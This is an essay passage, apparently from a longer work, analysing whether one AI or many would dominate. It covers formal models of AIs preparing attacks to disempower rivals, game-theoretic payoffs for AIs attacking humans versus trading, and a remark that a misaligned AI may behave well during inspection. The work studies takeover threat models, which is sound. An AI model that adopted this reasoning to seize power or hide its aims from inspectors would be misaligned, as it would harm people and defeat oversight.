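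Their reasons for expecting patchwork AGI are mostly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper models that are good enough, and a market of specialists develops. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents use tools and communicate with other agents, make the specialists easier to combine. The network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them stays expensive, but it could become dense very quickly if the cost falls to almost nothing. Patchwork AGI might emerge gradually, or it might emerge suddenly when somebody releases a better program for dividing work among agents. People might also be part of it, doing narrow or physical jobs for a network that sets its own objectives.

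A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a patchwork has no release date, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring networks for two signs. One is that a network routinely solves problems none of its members can solve, across a wide range of subjects. The other is that some agents form a stable cluster in constant contact, which could act as the network's core.

The technical half of this case has weakened since they made it. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A patchwork of agents adds less as each agent becomes able to do more alone. The argument from cost holds up better, because a cheap specialist can undercut even a very capable generalist on price.

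Genewein and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents that already match people, and ask how groups of them might become superintelligent. The groups could be fully automated companies, centrally run collectives of copies, or economies in which prices coordinate agents that know little about one another. Human organisations need layers of management partly because a person can talk to only so many others, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues leave open which form would do best and how much a collective of near-identical agents would gain beyond speed. Today's agent teams benefit mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation often consists only of different prompts.

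### When many agents are one power

A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and proposed two tests. Under the first, two groups of computers are separate AIs if both would go on pursuing goals competently after every cable between them was cut. The second test is whether the parts have different final goals, so that each has to reason strategically about the other's choices.

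A million copies of one model are many AIs by the cable test but may be only one by the goal test, which matters more for the balance of power and is harder to apply. The copies have different instructions, so one may bargain for a buyer while another bargains for the seller, making them opponents during that negotiation. They might still act together if their developer told them to, or if training had left both with an aim that outweighs their instructions. A group of agents counts as one power if its members would take the same side in a serious conflict, and nobody can tell that by counting how many agents are running.

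Uniform agents also have a weakness. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that intellectual breakthroughs come mostly from groups whose members think differently. They cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of experts on a hard enough problem, because when one member's method stalls, another's can make progress. Variety also stops a group from settling too early on the wrong answer, as copies of one model might all do. In the mid-twentieth century, an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few dissenters kept working on bacteria and turned out to be right.

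If this carries over to AI, an ecosystem of different AIs has an advantage over a leader whose agents are all alike. But the evidence comes mainly from human groups and simplified models of research. A leading company could also train or buy varied agents, so diversity protects the rest of the world from being overtaken only to the extent that the leader cannot reproduce it.

### A race between attack and defence

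*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models when one AI would defeat its rivals. In the simplest version, two power-seeking AIs appear one after the other. The leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the follower prepares a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival whose defence is unfinished.

The model has four lengths of time. Takeoff time, TT, is how long an AI needs to become free to act and capable of attacking or defending, and it is the same for both. Lag time, LT, is how far the follower starts behind the leader. AT and DT are the times it takes to prepare an attack and a defence. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack is ready at TT + AT and the defence at LT + TT + DT. TT appears on both sides and cancels, so the leader wins if

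AT < LT + DT.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the follower is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and both AIs survive. If it is 25 days behind, its defence would not be ready until day 35, so the leader attacks on day 30 and wins.

Takeoff time cancels out, but speed still matters. A faster AI can also prepare attacks and defences faster, so a lag of a given number of days gives the leader a larger advantage. If both AIs in the example work three times as fast and the follower is still 15 days behind, the leader's attack is ready on day 10, before the follower has started on its defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a case where slower work helps the follower. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader wins by 1. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, the follower finishes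 its defence with 24 to spare.

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defence would be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn rough beliefs about these times into a probability. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. If the attack takes longest, the result depends on whether the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time. They give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months, the attack to take days, and the defence to take about half as long as the attack.

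| Order of the three times, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The certain wins add up to 0.92, so somebody with these beliefs should assign at least that probability to a single winner. The number illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The two rows with the longest lags contribute 0.90 of the 0.92, so the result comes mostly from assuming that the lag is months and an attack takes days.

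Other assumptions reverse it. Using bell curves for the three times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the leader is almost certain to win if the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3. If the lag averages 15 and the attack 30, its chance drops to about 0.003. (The curves are narrow, which makes both results more extreme than anyone's real uncertainty would justify.)

They tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, at least in cyber conflict where neither side has spent much. If attacker and defender each find one security flaw, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker needs only one. With heavy spending, the defender may find and fix nearly all the flaws, and the advantage could then shift to the defender.

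### What changes when the assumptions go

The simple rule rests on eight assumptions. There are only two AIs, and both know which is ahead. The leader always attacks and the follower always defends, each as soon as it can. An attack always beats an unfinished defence and never beats a finished one. The AIs clash only once, neither knows what the other has decided, and they cannot bargain.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first let the AIs weigh costs and benefits. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of its chance of success, and let *V*, *F* and *N* be the values it places on victory, on a failed attack and on not attacking. It attacks if

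*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*.

If *V* is 100, *N* is 60 and *F* is 0, the leader attacks when it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack would also bring retaliation or the loss of valuable trade, so that *F* is −100, the leader needs a chance above 80%. If failing is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough to justify an attack. The follower should nearly always defend, because an attack on an undefended AI destroys it.

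Letting either AI attack or defend makes little difference. If the leader defends itself, the follower's attack succeeds only when AT + LT is less than DT, and the leader may well attack first. Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more, because an AI that may be the follower has to consider that an attack could already be on its way. This makes defending more attractive and attacking less so.

Extra rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the leader must satisfy the rule against each of them while dividing its resources among the attacks. Rivals with different designs have different weaknesses, so a plan that works against one may fail against another.

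Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend at more length their assumption that AIs cannot bargain. War is costly, so there is usually a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon offered two reasons why rational opponents fight anyway: each may gain by misrepresenting its strength, or neither may be able to trust the other to keep a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both would apply to AIs. A follower that gives up resources in exchange for peace makes the leader stronger, and the leader remains just as free to attack later. If trade were valuable enough for the leader to keep its word, more than one AI could survive.

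The model's weakest point is how it represents an attack. To disempower a rival AI permanently, the leader would have to destroy every backup of it and deal with the company that built it and the government that protects that company. This would take much longer than breaking into a network, and a government can retaliate with weapons that have nothing to do with AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein based their model on cybersecurity and say that a conflict between AIs and humans would call for a different one. Every powerful AI in 2026 is backed by humans, so disempowering one within a few days looks implausible for now, even if breaking into its computers takes only hours.

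### The head start against the doubling time

In the simple model, a finished defence holds no matter how much stronger the attacker becomes. Bostrom thought the outcome depended on relative strength, and gave an example of how a lead could grow. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then become superintelligent three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff matters if the chance of victory depends on relative capability.

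A rough test compares the leader's head start with the time it takes for self-improvement to double an AI's capability. If both sides grow at the same rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(head start ÷ doubling time).

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a system with a three-month head start is about 1.8 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every week, the same head start amounts to 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000. Small leads are decisive only if self-improvement is fast relative to the lead. Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing, in less precise terms, about whether this condition would hold.

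The factor by which the leader is ahead stays constant while both sides grow at the same rate. If growth slows as an AI becomes more capable, the follower catches up, and if growth accelerates, the factor keeps rising. The length of each round of improvement also matters. If every round means training a new model for several months, a three-month lead is shorter than one round. An AI that could improve itself by writing better tools, or by learning as it worked, might complete many rounds in that time.

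Neither 1.8 nor 8,000 is an estimate of anybody's actual lead. The figure of 3.6 months comes from METR's report of November 2026, which found that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about that often. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks are in software. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at research or twice as hard to defeat. The trend also reflects everything companies do to improve their models, including buying more chips, so it does not isolate the effect of AI improving AI.

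Even a thousandfold gain was too little for the billion-dollar team in Christiano's 2014 example, so a factor of 1.8 is far too small. A factor of 8,000 might be enough, especially since the leading AI companies are now far larger than that team.

The discussion so far treats the two sides as improving separately, but some improvements spread. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement. In the first, AI writes better code and designs for the next AI, which a company can try to keep secret. In the second, AI produces papers, proofs, software tools and training data for later AIs to reuse, and rivals can use them too once they are public. In the third, a group of agents divides up its work more efficiently and uses the resources it saves to add more agents, which favours whoever can already run the most. Hanson expected improvements to spread to rivals, while Yudkowsky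 expected them to stay with whoever made them, and each may be right about a different kind.

Physical limits would slow the leader as well. Even superhumanly fast AI researchers must run ever larger experiments, wait for the results, and wait for chip factories to be built. They also need reliable ways to tell whether a new system is better than the last, including at things no human can do. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think that self-improvement could stall or go wrong without a solution. These obstacles would slow the follower too, but they make a doubling time of a week harder to believe.

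### Coalitions against the leader

A leader that could defeat any one rival may still be unable to defeat several at once. States have often joined forces against the strongest among them, as European powers did against Louis XIV and Napoleon. AIs or their owners would have the same reason to do so, since each can see that a leader that defeats the others one by one will eventually attack it too.

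If the strengths of allies add up, two rivals can together outweigh a leader that is 1.8 times as strong as each of them, and they will stay ahead as long as all three grow at the same rate. But it would take about 8,000 rivals to balance a leader 8,000 times as strong as each, and there may not be that many.

A leader that grows faster than its rivals can also overtake a coalition that starts out stronger. Suppose the leader begins 1.8 times as strong as each of four rivals, so the four together are more than twice as strong as the leader. Its capability doubles every three months, and theirs every four. The leader's advantage over each rival then doubles every year, and after about 14 months it is stronger than all four combined.

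The rivals in this example have about a year to act, but it is hard for them to notice that they need to if the leader keeps its best AI inside the company. Each member of a coalition would also prefer that the others bear the burden of a confrontation, and the leader can offer any of them a private deal. But a coalition may succeed without conquering the leader, either by cutting off its supply of chips or by pooling research so that the members grow faster together than they would apart. Coalitions make a single winner much less likely when leads are short and growth is steady, but they offer little protection against a sudden jump that nobody outside the leading company expects.

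### How far ahead the leaders are

The leading companies are very close in public rankings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On a chess-style rating scale like this one, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were further back, at 1,449 and 1,424.

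Votes on a model's answers are weak evidence of who would win a conflict, and the tests above require leads measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, averaging 7.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also months behind. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months in early 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

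The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, the skill that matters most for attack and defence times. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a separate Epoch AI index of this skill. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Whether a single system wins depends on how far behind its nearest rival is, and among the top American companies that lag appears to be short. The longer lags affect how many other systems would survive. If a leader needs 60 days to prepare an attack and its rivals need 10 to prepare a defence, then by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule the leader would defeat everyone more than 50 days behind, including everyone who relied on open-weight models, but not a rival two weeks behind. That would leave a few powerful systems and no open market of independent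 ones.

However, falling prices would give almost anyone access to abilities that only a few companies can afford now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But they make an exception for adversarial situations, where a model that used to be the best may not be good enough. Cheap AI could fill the economy with independent agents and still leave military and cyber power with a few companies or states.

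Benchmark lags are an imperfect measure of the lag in the takeoff model, which is the time between the start of one AI's takeoff and the start of the next. Benchmarks also mainly cover released systems. The leading companies have stronger unreleased systems, so the real gaps could be wider or narrower than the public ones.

The number of agents is growing much faster than the number of companies that can run the best ones. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A single agent would need roughly a century to work that many hours. All 10,000 belonged to one company and worked on one problem, so they did not add to the number of independent powers. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective computing power will grow ten-billionfold over the next decade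 if the trends of the past decade continue. It would then be possible to run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. Whoever owned the most computers would presumably own most of them.

AI is also taking over part of AI research, which could shorten the doubling time and so make existing leads matter more. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Coming up with new ideas has proved harder. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but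 they already knew about the method.

These results suggest that AI is speeding up research that people still direct, which is some way from an AI that doubles its own capability every week. They don't measure how quickly AI could double its own capability, because that depends on the whole cycle in which one generation of AI builds the next, including experiments and training runs. If one company shortened that cycle from months to weeks, a lead too small to show up in public rankings could become decisive before its rivals released another model.

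## The case that many AIs would keep one another in check

If no single AI outgrows the rest, accelerationists can argue that people would be safe even if AI is capable of harm. They can say that several powerful AIs would obstruct one another, and that some would be aligned and would defend people. They can also say that developers could learn from failures that did not end the world, and that AIs could buy what they wanted from people instead of taking it. Writers developed these claims separately, and few of them call themselves accelerationists. Together, the claims are the best reason to think that building many AIs quickly could turn out well.

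### Rivals that block a takeover

Rival AIs have a reason to join forces against an AI that is about to dominate them, whether or not they care about people, so this part of the case works even if nobody has solved alignment. LeCun makes the case by comparing AI with companies. In an interview that Gizmodo quoted, LeCun said that most companies work for neither good nor evil but just maximise profits, and that "checks and balances" keep the economy from going haywire. LeCun expects checks and balances to work for AI too.

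But most of the checks on companies don't come from other companies. A factory's competitors rarely stop it from polluting a river. A government does that with inspectors and courts, and it can because it is far stronger than any factory. Governments couldn't restrain AIs this way if the AIs had become stronger than them.

LeCun once suggested, half in jest, that people could build a narrow AI to defeat an evil general AI. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to LeCun's doubts about AI risk but took this suggestion as a joke and didn't address it. The suggestion has some merit, since a defender doesn't have to be good at everything. But a narrow AI defends against the attack its builders had in mind, and a more general opponent can choose a different one.

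An unfriendly AI that resists a takeover is only protecting its own position. It has no reason to object when another AI empties a pension fund or ruins a water supply, so a balance of power could last for decades among AIs that all treated people badly.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on decentralised AI, gives another reason to want a balance of power, which applies even before anyone tries to take over. If one project looks likely to win everything, rival states with nuclear weapons may attack it before it can. A balance gives them less reason to attack. The essay accepts that a balance also puts dangerous technology in more hands, and argues only that people have compared the two kinds of risk too little.

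### A one-in-ten chance, many times over

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose attack-and-defence model suggests when one AI would defeat its rivals, think people should hope that none does. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 90% chance of being ruled by an unaligned AI. If many AIs survive, the law of large numbers makes it very likely that about 10% of them are aligned.

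If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of *n* AIs is aligned is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 65% for ten AIs and more than 99% for fifty. With a thousand AIs, there is a 95% chance that the aligned share will be between about 8% and 12%. The average share is 10% however many AIs there are. A larger population only narrows the spread around that average, so humanity would be almost certain to have a minority of AIs on its side instead of gambling on having any.

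The merit of that exchange depends on what a friendly tenth of the AIs could do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect humanity to survive if the aligned AIs reach a critical mass. They add that even among mostly unfriendly AIs, people might have some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They also see a danger that AIs could fight one another for years and humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty", which would not happen under a single ruler. On balance, they tentatively prefer many AIs.

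The size of the critical mass matters more than their discussion suggests. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, and people are safe only if at least a quarter of AIs are aligned. A single AI then gives humanity a 10% chance of safety, but a thousand independent AIs give it practically none, because the aligned share will almost never get that far above a tenth. A large population helps if the required share is below the average aligned share and hurts if it is above. The aligned AIs' share of power also matters, and it may differ from their share of the population.

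An "aligned" AI might also not be aligned with humanity as a whole. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that two hostile groups of people could each align an AI to their own narrow interests. The two AIs would then be in conflict, and neither would be the advocate for humanity that the thought experiment requires.

### When AIs go wrong together

The law of large numbers applies here only if each AI's alignment is mostly independent of the others'. But copies from one company share a base model, and different companies train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods and under the same commercial incentives. If a standard training method rewards AIs for looking helpful instead of being helpful, it may do so at every company that uses it. When AIs go wrong together because of what they share, it is called correlated failure.

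A formula from statistics shows how much it matters. Let *p* be each AI's chance of being aligned, *n* the number of AIs, and ρ the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they always turn out the same way. The variance of the aligned share is

*p*(1 − *p*)[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ].

As AIs are added, the 1/*n* term shrinks towards zero and the other term grows towards ρ. Adding AIs therefore can't lower the variance below a floor set by ρ. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a typical distance between the aligned share and its average. The table uses *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000.

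| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the aligned share | Independent AIs that would give the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand AIs give about as much protection against bad luck as two independent ones.

A coin flip can illustrate how the share of aligned AIs could average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.21. On heads, each of the thousand AIs has its own 10% chance of being aligned. On tails, there is a single 10% chance that all of them are aligned, and otherwise none is. Overall, there is a 50% chance that about a tenth of the AIs are aligned, a 5% chance that all are, and a 45% chance that none is. The chance that none is aligned would be negligible if the AIs were independent, and 90% if there were only one AI. Related AIs are still better than one in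 this example, but a 45% chance of having no aligned AI is far from the thought experiment's near-certainty of having at least one.

These values of ρ are illustrative, and ρ would be hard to measure. Two models may make different mistakes in chemistry and still share a dangerous aim, or make the same mistakes and have different aims. Correlation can also help. If people need more than a tenth of AIs to be aligned, their best hope is that one good training method works for nearly all of them.

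### Failures that are not final

In a world with many AIs, developers get more than one attempt at alignment, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers a great advantage. If the first very capable AI turns out badly but can't dominate the others, developers can study what went wrong before they build the next. Millidge points out that researchers in 2015, who had never seen anything like GPT-4, could not have written down a method for aligning it. A few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well. LeCun's comparison with jet engines also relies on developers learning by trial and error.

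A civilisation can tolerate some risk from powerful AIs if the risk falls quickly, and it falls only if people learn from failures. Suppose the first generation of powerful AIs has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. If developers learn nothing and every later generation carries the same risk, the chance of getting through twenty generations without such a catastrophe is about 12%. If each generation is half as risky as the last, the chance of getting through any number of them is about 81%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

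To learn from a crash, investigators need to know that it happened, find the cause, and keep the same design from flying again. The Foresight essay gives some reason for optimism about finding faults, because large numbers of users find problems in released models that the companies' own testers missed. A monopoly might do less of this testing. But a misaligned AI, unlike an aeroplane, may have a reason to behave well during inspection. Grounding a design is also harder with AI. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

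Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about the first AI strong enough to kill everyone applies however many developers there are, so trial and error is a poor way to deal with that AI. The warning has less force during the long period before then, when AIs can cause real damage but other AIs and institutions can still contain it. That period will be shorter if AI improves quickly, as it would in a fast race.

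### Trade and law

Hanson places hope in law rather than in robots' values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson reports asking a class of economics undergraduates what sort of future robots they would like. Most wanted robots that were weak, short-lived and easy to kill, which Hanson compares to wanting stupid, sickly immigrants so as to feel superior. Hanson argues that sensible people would want capable, law-abiding neighbours with something to trade, and that it matters little what robots want if they get it by exchange.

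Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson compares our position to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they look for a place that respects their savings. Hanson expects AIs to respect human savings because they will need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covers AIs and people, AIs that break it to rob humans weaken the rules that protect their own property.

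The link between protecting AI property and protecting human property depends on there being many AIs, since a single ruling AI would have no other AIs to keep the peace with. It also depends on AIs having no easy way to distinguish the two kinds of property. Human legal systems have often protected one group's property and not another's, and AIs could probably write a rule that protects only AI property.

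Two early replies to Hanson came from the forum LessWrong. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* concedes that people with different tastes can live together under one law, but holds that an AI that wanted people to have good lives would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* considers when a powerful AI would gain by taking a person's property. At first glance, it gains if the property is worth more, after the cost of stealing it, than anything the person would produce with it. The more easily AIs can replace human workers, the more often that will be true.

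Salib and Goldstein turned the hope for trade into a formal model. In it, AIs start with no legal rights, so a company may switch off or retrain any AI whose goals it dislikes. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

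Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could enforce the treaty.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations can. An AI could then earn computing time by designing a vaccine. Such deals are small enough for courts to enforce. In the model, each deal is worth 3 points to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it would get from a successful surprise attack.

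They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals before trade becomes the better choice. That is true only for very patient traders. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. The same limit applies if *d* is the chance that trade survives another round. At one deal a day, an AI would do better to attack at once if it put the chance of trade collapsing above about 20% a year. The payoffs are invented, so the 20% is only illustrative, but the argument works only if AIs expect trade to last.

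AIs must also expect people to choose trade. Once trade is valuable enough, mutual trade is stable, but so is mutual attack, because neither side wants to trade with an attacker. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to do the same. At 15,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that legal rights for AIs would help by publicly signaling that humans mean to cooperate.

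All this assumes that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might have something to sell for a long time, even if AIs become better at every task. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers, and was short of computer chips, might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use every chip to find primes. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, so an AI that was short of energy would gain by taking the power supply and letting people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would stop protecting people if human labour lost its value to AIs, or if AIs became strong enough to defeat people with almost no losses.

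Salib and Goldstein's model has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". They suggest in a footnote that this may be realistic at first, because copies of one AI with the same goals could act as a single decision-maker. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on AIs checking one another, and accelerationists can use it even if one AI becomes more powerful than the others, as long as that AI isn't too strong. But it isn't a general argument for leaving AI alone, since they would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. They think each of these could upset the balance that makes trade attractive.

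The abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) questions whether AIs would value law at all. People benefit from general rules partly because they forget things, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those weaknesses have less reason to want rules. This is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument than for Salib and Goldstein's, which requires only that AIs prefer the profits of trade to the risks of war.

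### When one attacker is enough

Every part of the case so far assumes that good AIs can stop bad ones, or at least repair the damage they do. This depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or surviving an attack. Human societies function well despite having many criminals, because one criminal can do only limited damage and the majority can lock that person up afterwards. If every criminal could destroy a continent, having a law-abiding majority would do little to keep people safe.

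Suppose that 990 of a thousand AIs are aligned and ten are hostile. If each hostile AI has a 1% chance per year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is about 90% over one year and about 37% over ten. Because the harm is irreversible, the number of dangerous attackers matters more than the size of the aligned majority, and adding a thousand more aligned AIs improves these odds only if they make the hostile ones less likely to succeed.

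An engineered pathogen is the clearest example of harm that a majority of aligned AIs might not be able to undo. Once released, it spreads by itself. Defenders have to detect it, design a treatment, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Only the design can happen at the speed of software, so aligned AIs might produce a vaccine formula in an afternoon and still wait months for factories and clinics. Defenders do have some advantages, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and physical skill, and defenders can watch for the purchases. But a single successful attack could kill more people than any later response could save.

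Defence against cyberattack can move almost as fast as the attack. A programmer who fixes a security hole can send the repair around the world within hours, organisations can restore lost data from backups, and defenders can run the same AI on their own code before attackers do. Salib and Goldstein report that Anthropic considered its Mythos model, announced in April 2026, too good at finding and exploiting security holes for public release. Holding back such a model gives defenders time, but open-weight models are only months behind, and some hospitals and power stations take years to replace old software. A cyberattack on the systems that keep people alive can also do permanent harm, so cyberattacks differ from pathogens only in degree.

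The balance between attack and defence may differ from field to field. An intelligent attacker will look for the field with the weakest defences, so strong cyber defences don't make up for weak biological ones. This advantage for the attacker is probably the greatest weakness in the argument that many AIs would keep one another in check. The ecosystems and markets that people cite as proof that competition finds a balance are also the ones that survived. Hundreds of fish species disappeared from Lake Victoria after people introduced the Nile perch, yet the lake may well look balanced to someone who visits it now.

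### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed deliberately shifting the balance towards defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), written partly in answer to Andreessen's manifesto, he agrees with the accelerationists that technology has mostly been good and that a world government strong enough to control AI would be dangerous. But he asks developers to favour technologies that help people protect themselves, an approach he calls d/acc, where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. Examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and tools that help people tell true claims from false ones.

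The Foresight essay describes a working example from software, the seL4 microkernel. This small core of an operating system gives each component access only to what its task requires, so an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't get the rest. Its designers proved mathematically that the separation holds, and systems built on it withstood an attack exercise by DARPA, the American defence research agency. This is encouraging because it shows that engineers can shift the balance towards the defender. The essay also notes that some other protective tools, such as those that let AI work on encrypted data, are still much costlier and harder to use than ordinary tools.

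Some critics think d/acc is too slow. An AI company can train a new model in months, but improving ventilation in a country's schools and offices takes many years. Others doubt that developers can keep defence separate from attack. A program that finds security holes can help attackers as well as defenders, and research on treating a disease can reveal how to make it worse. Private investors also tend to fund less clean air than the public needs, because it protects everyone in a building, including people who paid nothing. These objections suggest that a race in which everything speeds up together will not produce enough protective technology in time, though they do not show that such technology is a bad investment.

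Buterin seems to agree, even though he is a defensive accelerationist. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he argued that accelerating good technologies might not be enough if superintelligence came soon, and discussed hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

Buterin also doubted that a balance among many AIs would last. Ethereum's developers have worked for years to stop any one program from running most of the network, since a bug in a dominant program could bring down the whole system. This has taken constant effort because users drift towards the most popular program. AI companies' customers may do the same, and the correlation between AIs would then rise without anyone deciding it should.

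Millidge pointed out that better defences would stop a misaligned AI from defeating its rivals, but also stop an aligned AI from disarming misaligned ones. Such defences therefore make a lasting world of many AIs more likely, including misaligned ones that people would have to live with.

### Whether a balance protects the weak

A balance of power protects those who hold some of the power. Europe's great powers spent much of the eighteenth century preventing one another from becoming dominant, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves until nothing was left. Each took land partly so that its neighbours would not gain on it, and the balance among the three survived. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right that small states can gain influence by joining coalitions, but only if those states offer something that the larger members want.

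People would have a lot to bargain with at first. They own the chips, run the power stations and control the courts and armies, and an AI that wanted their support would have to offer something for it. These assets could pass to AIs over time, partly through the trade that is supposed to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein note that trade in existing resources protects people only until the resources have changed hands. After that, people's protection depends on the value of their work.

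The gains would not reach everyone, either. In a model where "humans" are one player, a payment to the owner of a data centre counts the same as a payment to someone with no property and no job. Salib and Goldstein expect that people will keep buying services from one another while AI discoveries make the whole economy richer. That is plausible as long as AIs have better uses for their time than competing with human teachers and hairdressers. Even then, many people would depend on decisions about prices and resources in which they had no say.

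The Foresight essay suggests giving everybody a personal AI that looks for good deals, negotiates and checks that the other side keeps its word. Rich people already have lawyers and agents for this, so cheap personal AIs would help people who don't. But a personal AI is useful only if it is loyal to its user. Most people would presumably rent theirs from a few large companies, and millions of personal AIs running on the same model could share a flaw.

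Legal rights help the weak when somebody stronger has a reason to enforce them. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could not recover what they had lent to a prisoner, so they became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The king and nobles had strong commercial reasons to stop the seizures but could do little against the church, and the seizures went on. Salib and Goldstein use this example to explain why AIs would need protection from people, but it applies just as well to people who live among AIs and hold valuable property they can't defend themselves.

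## Whether AIs would join forces against people

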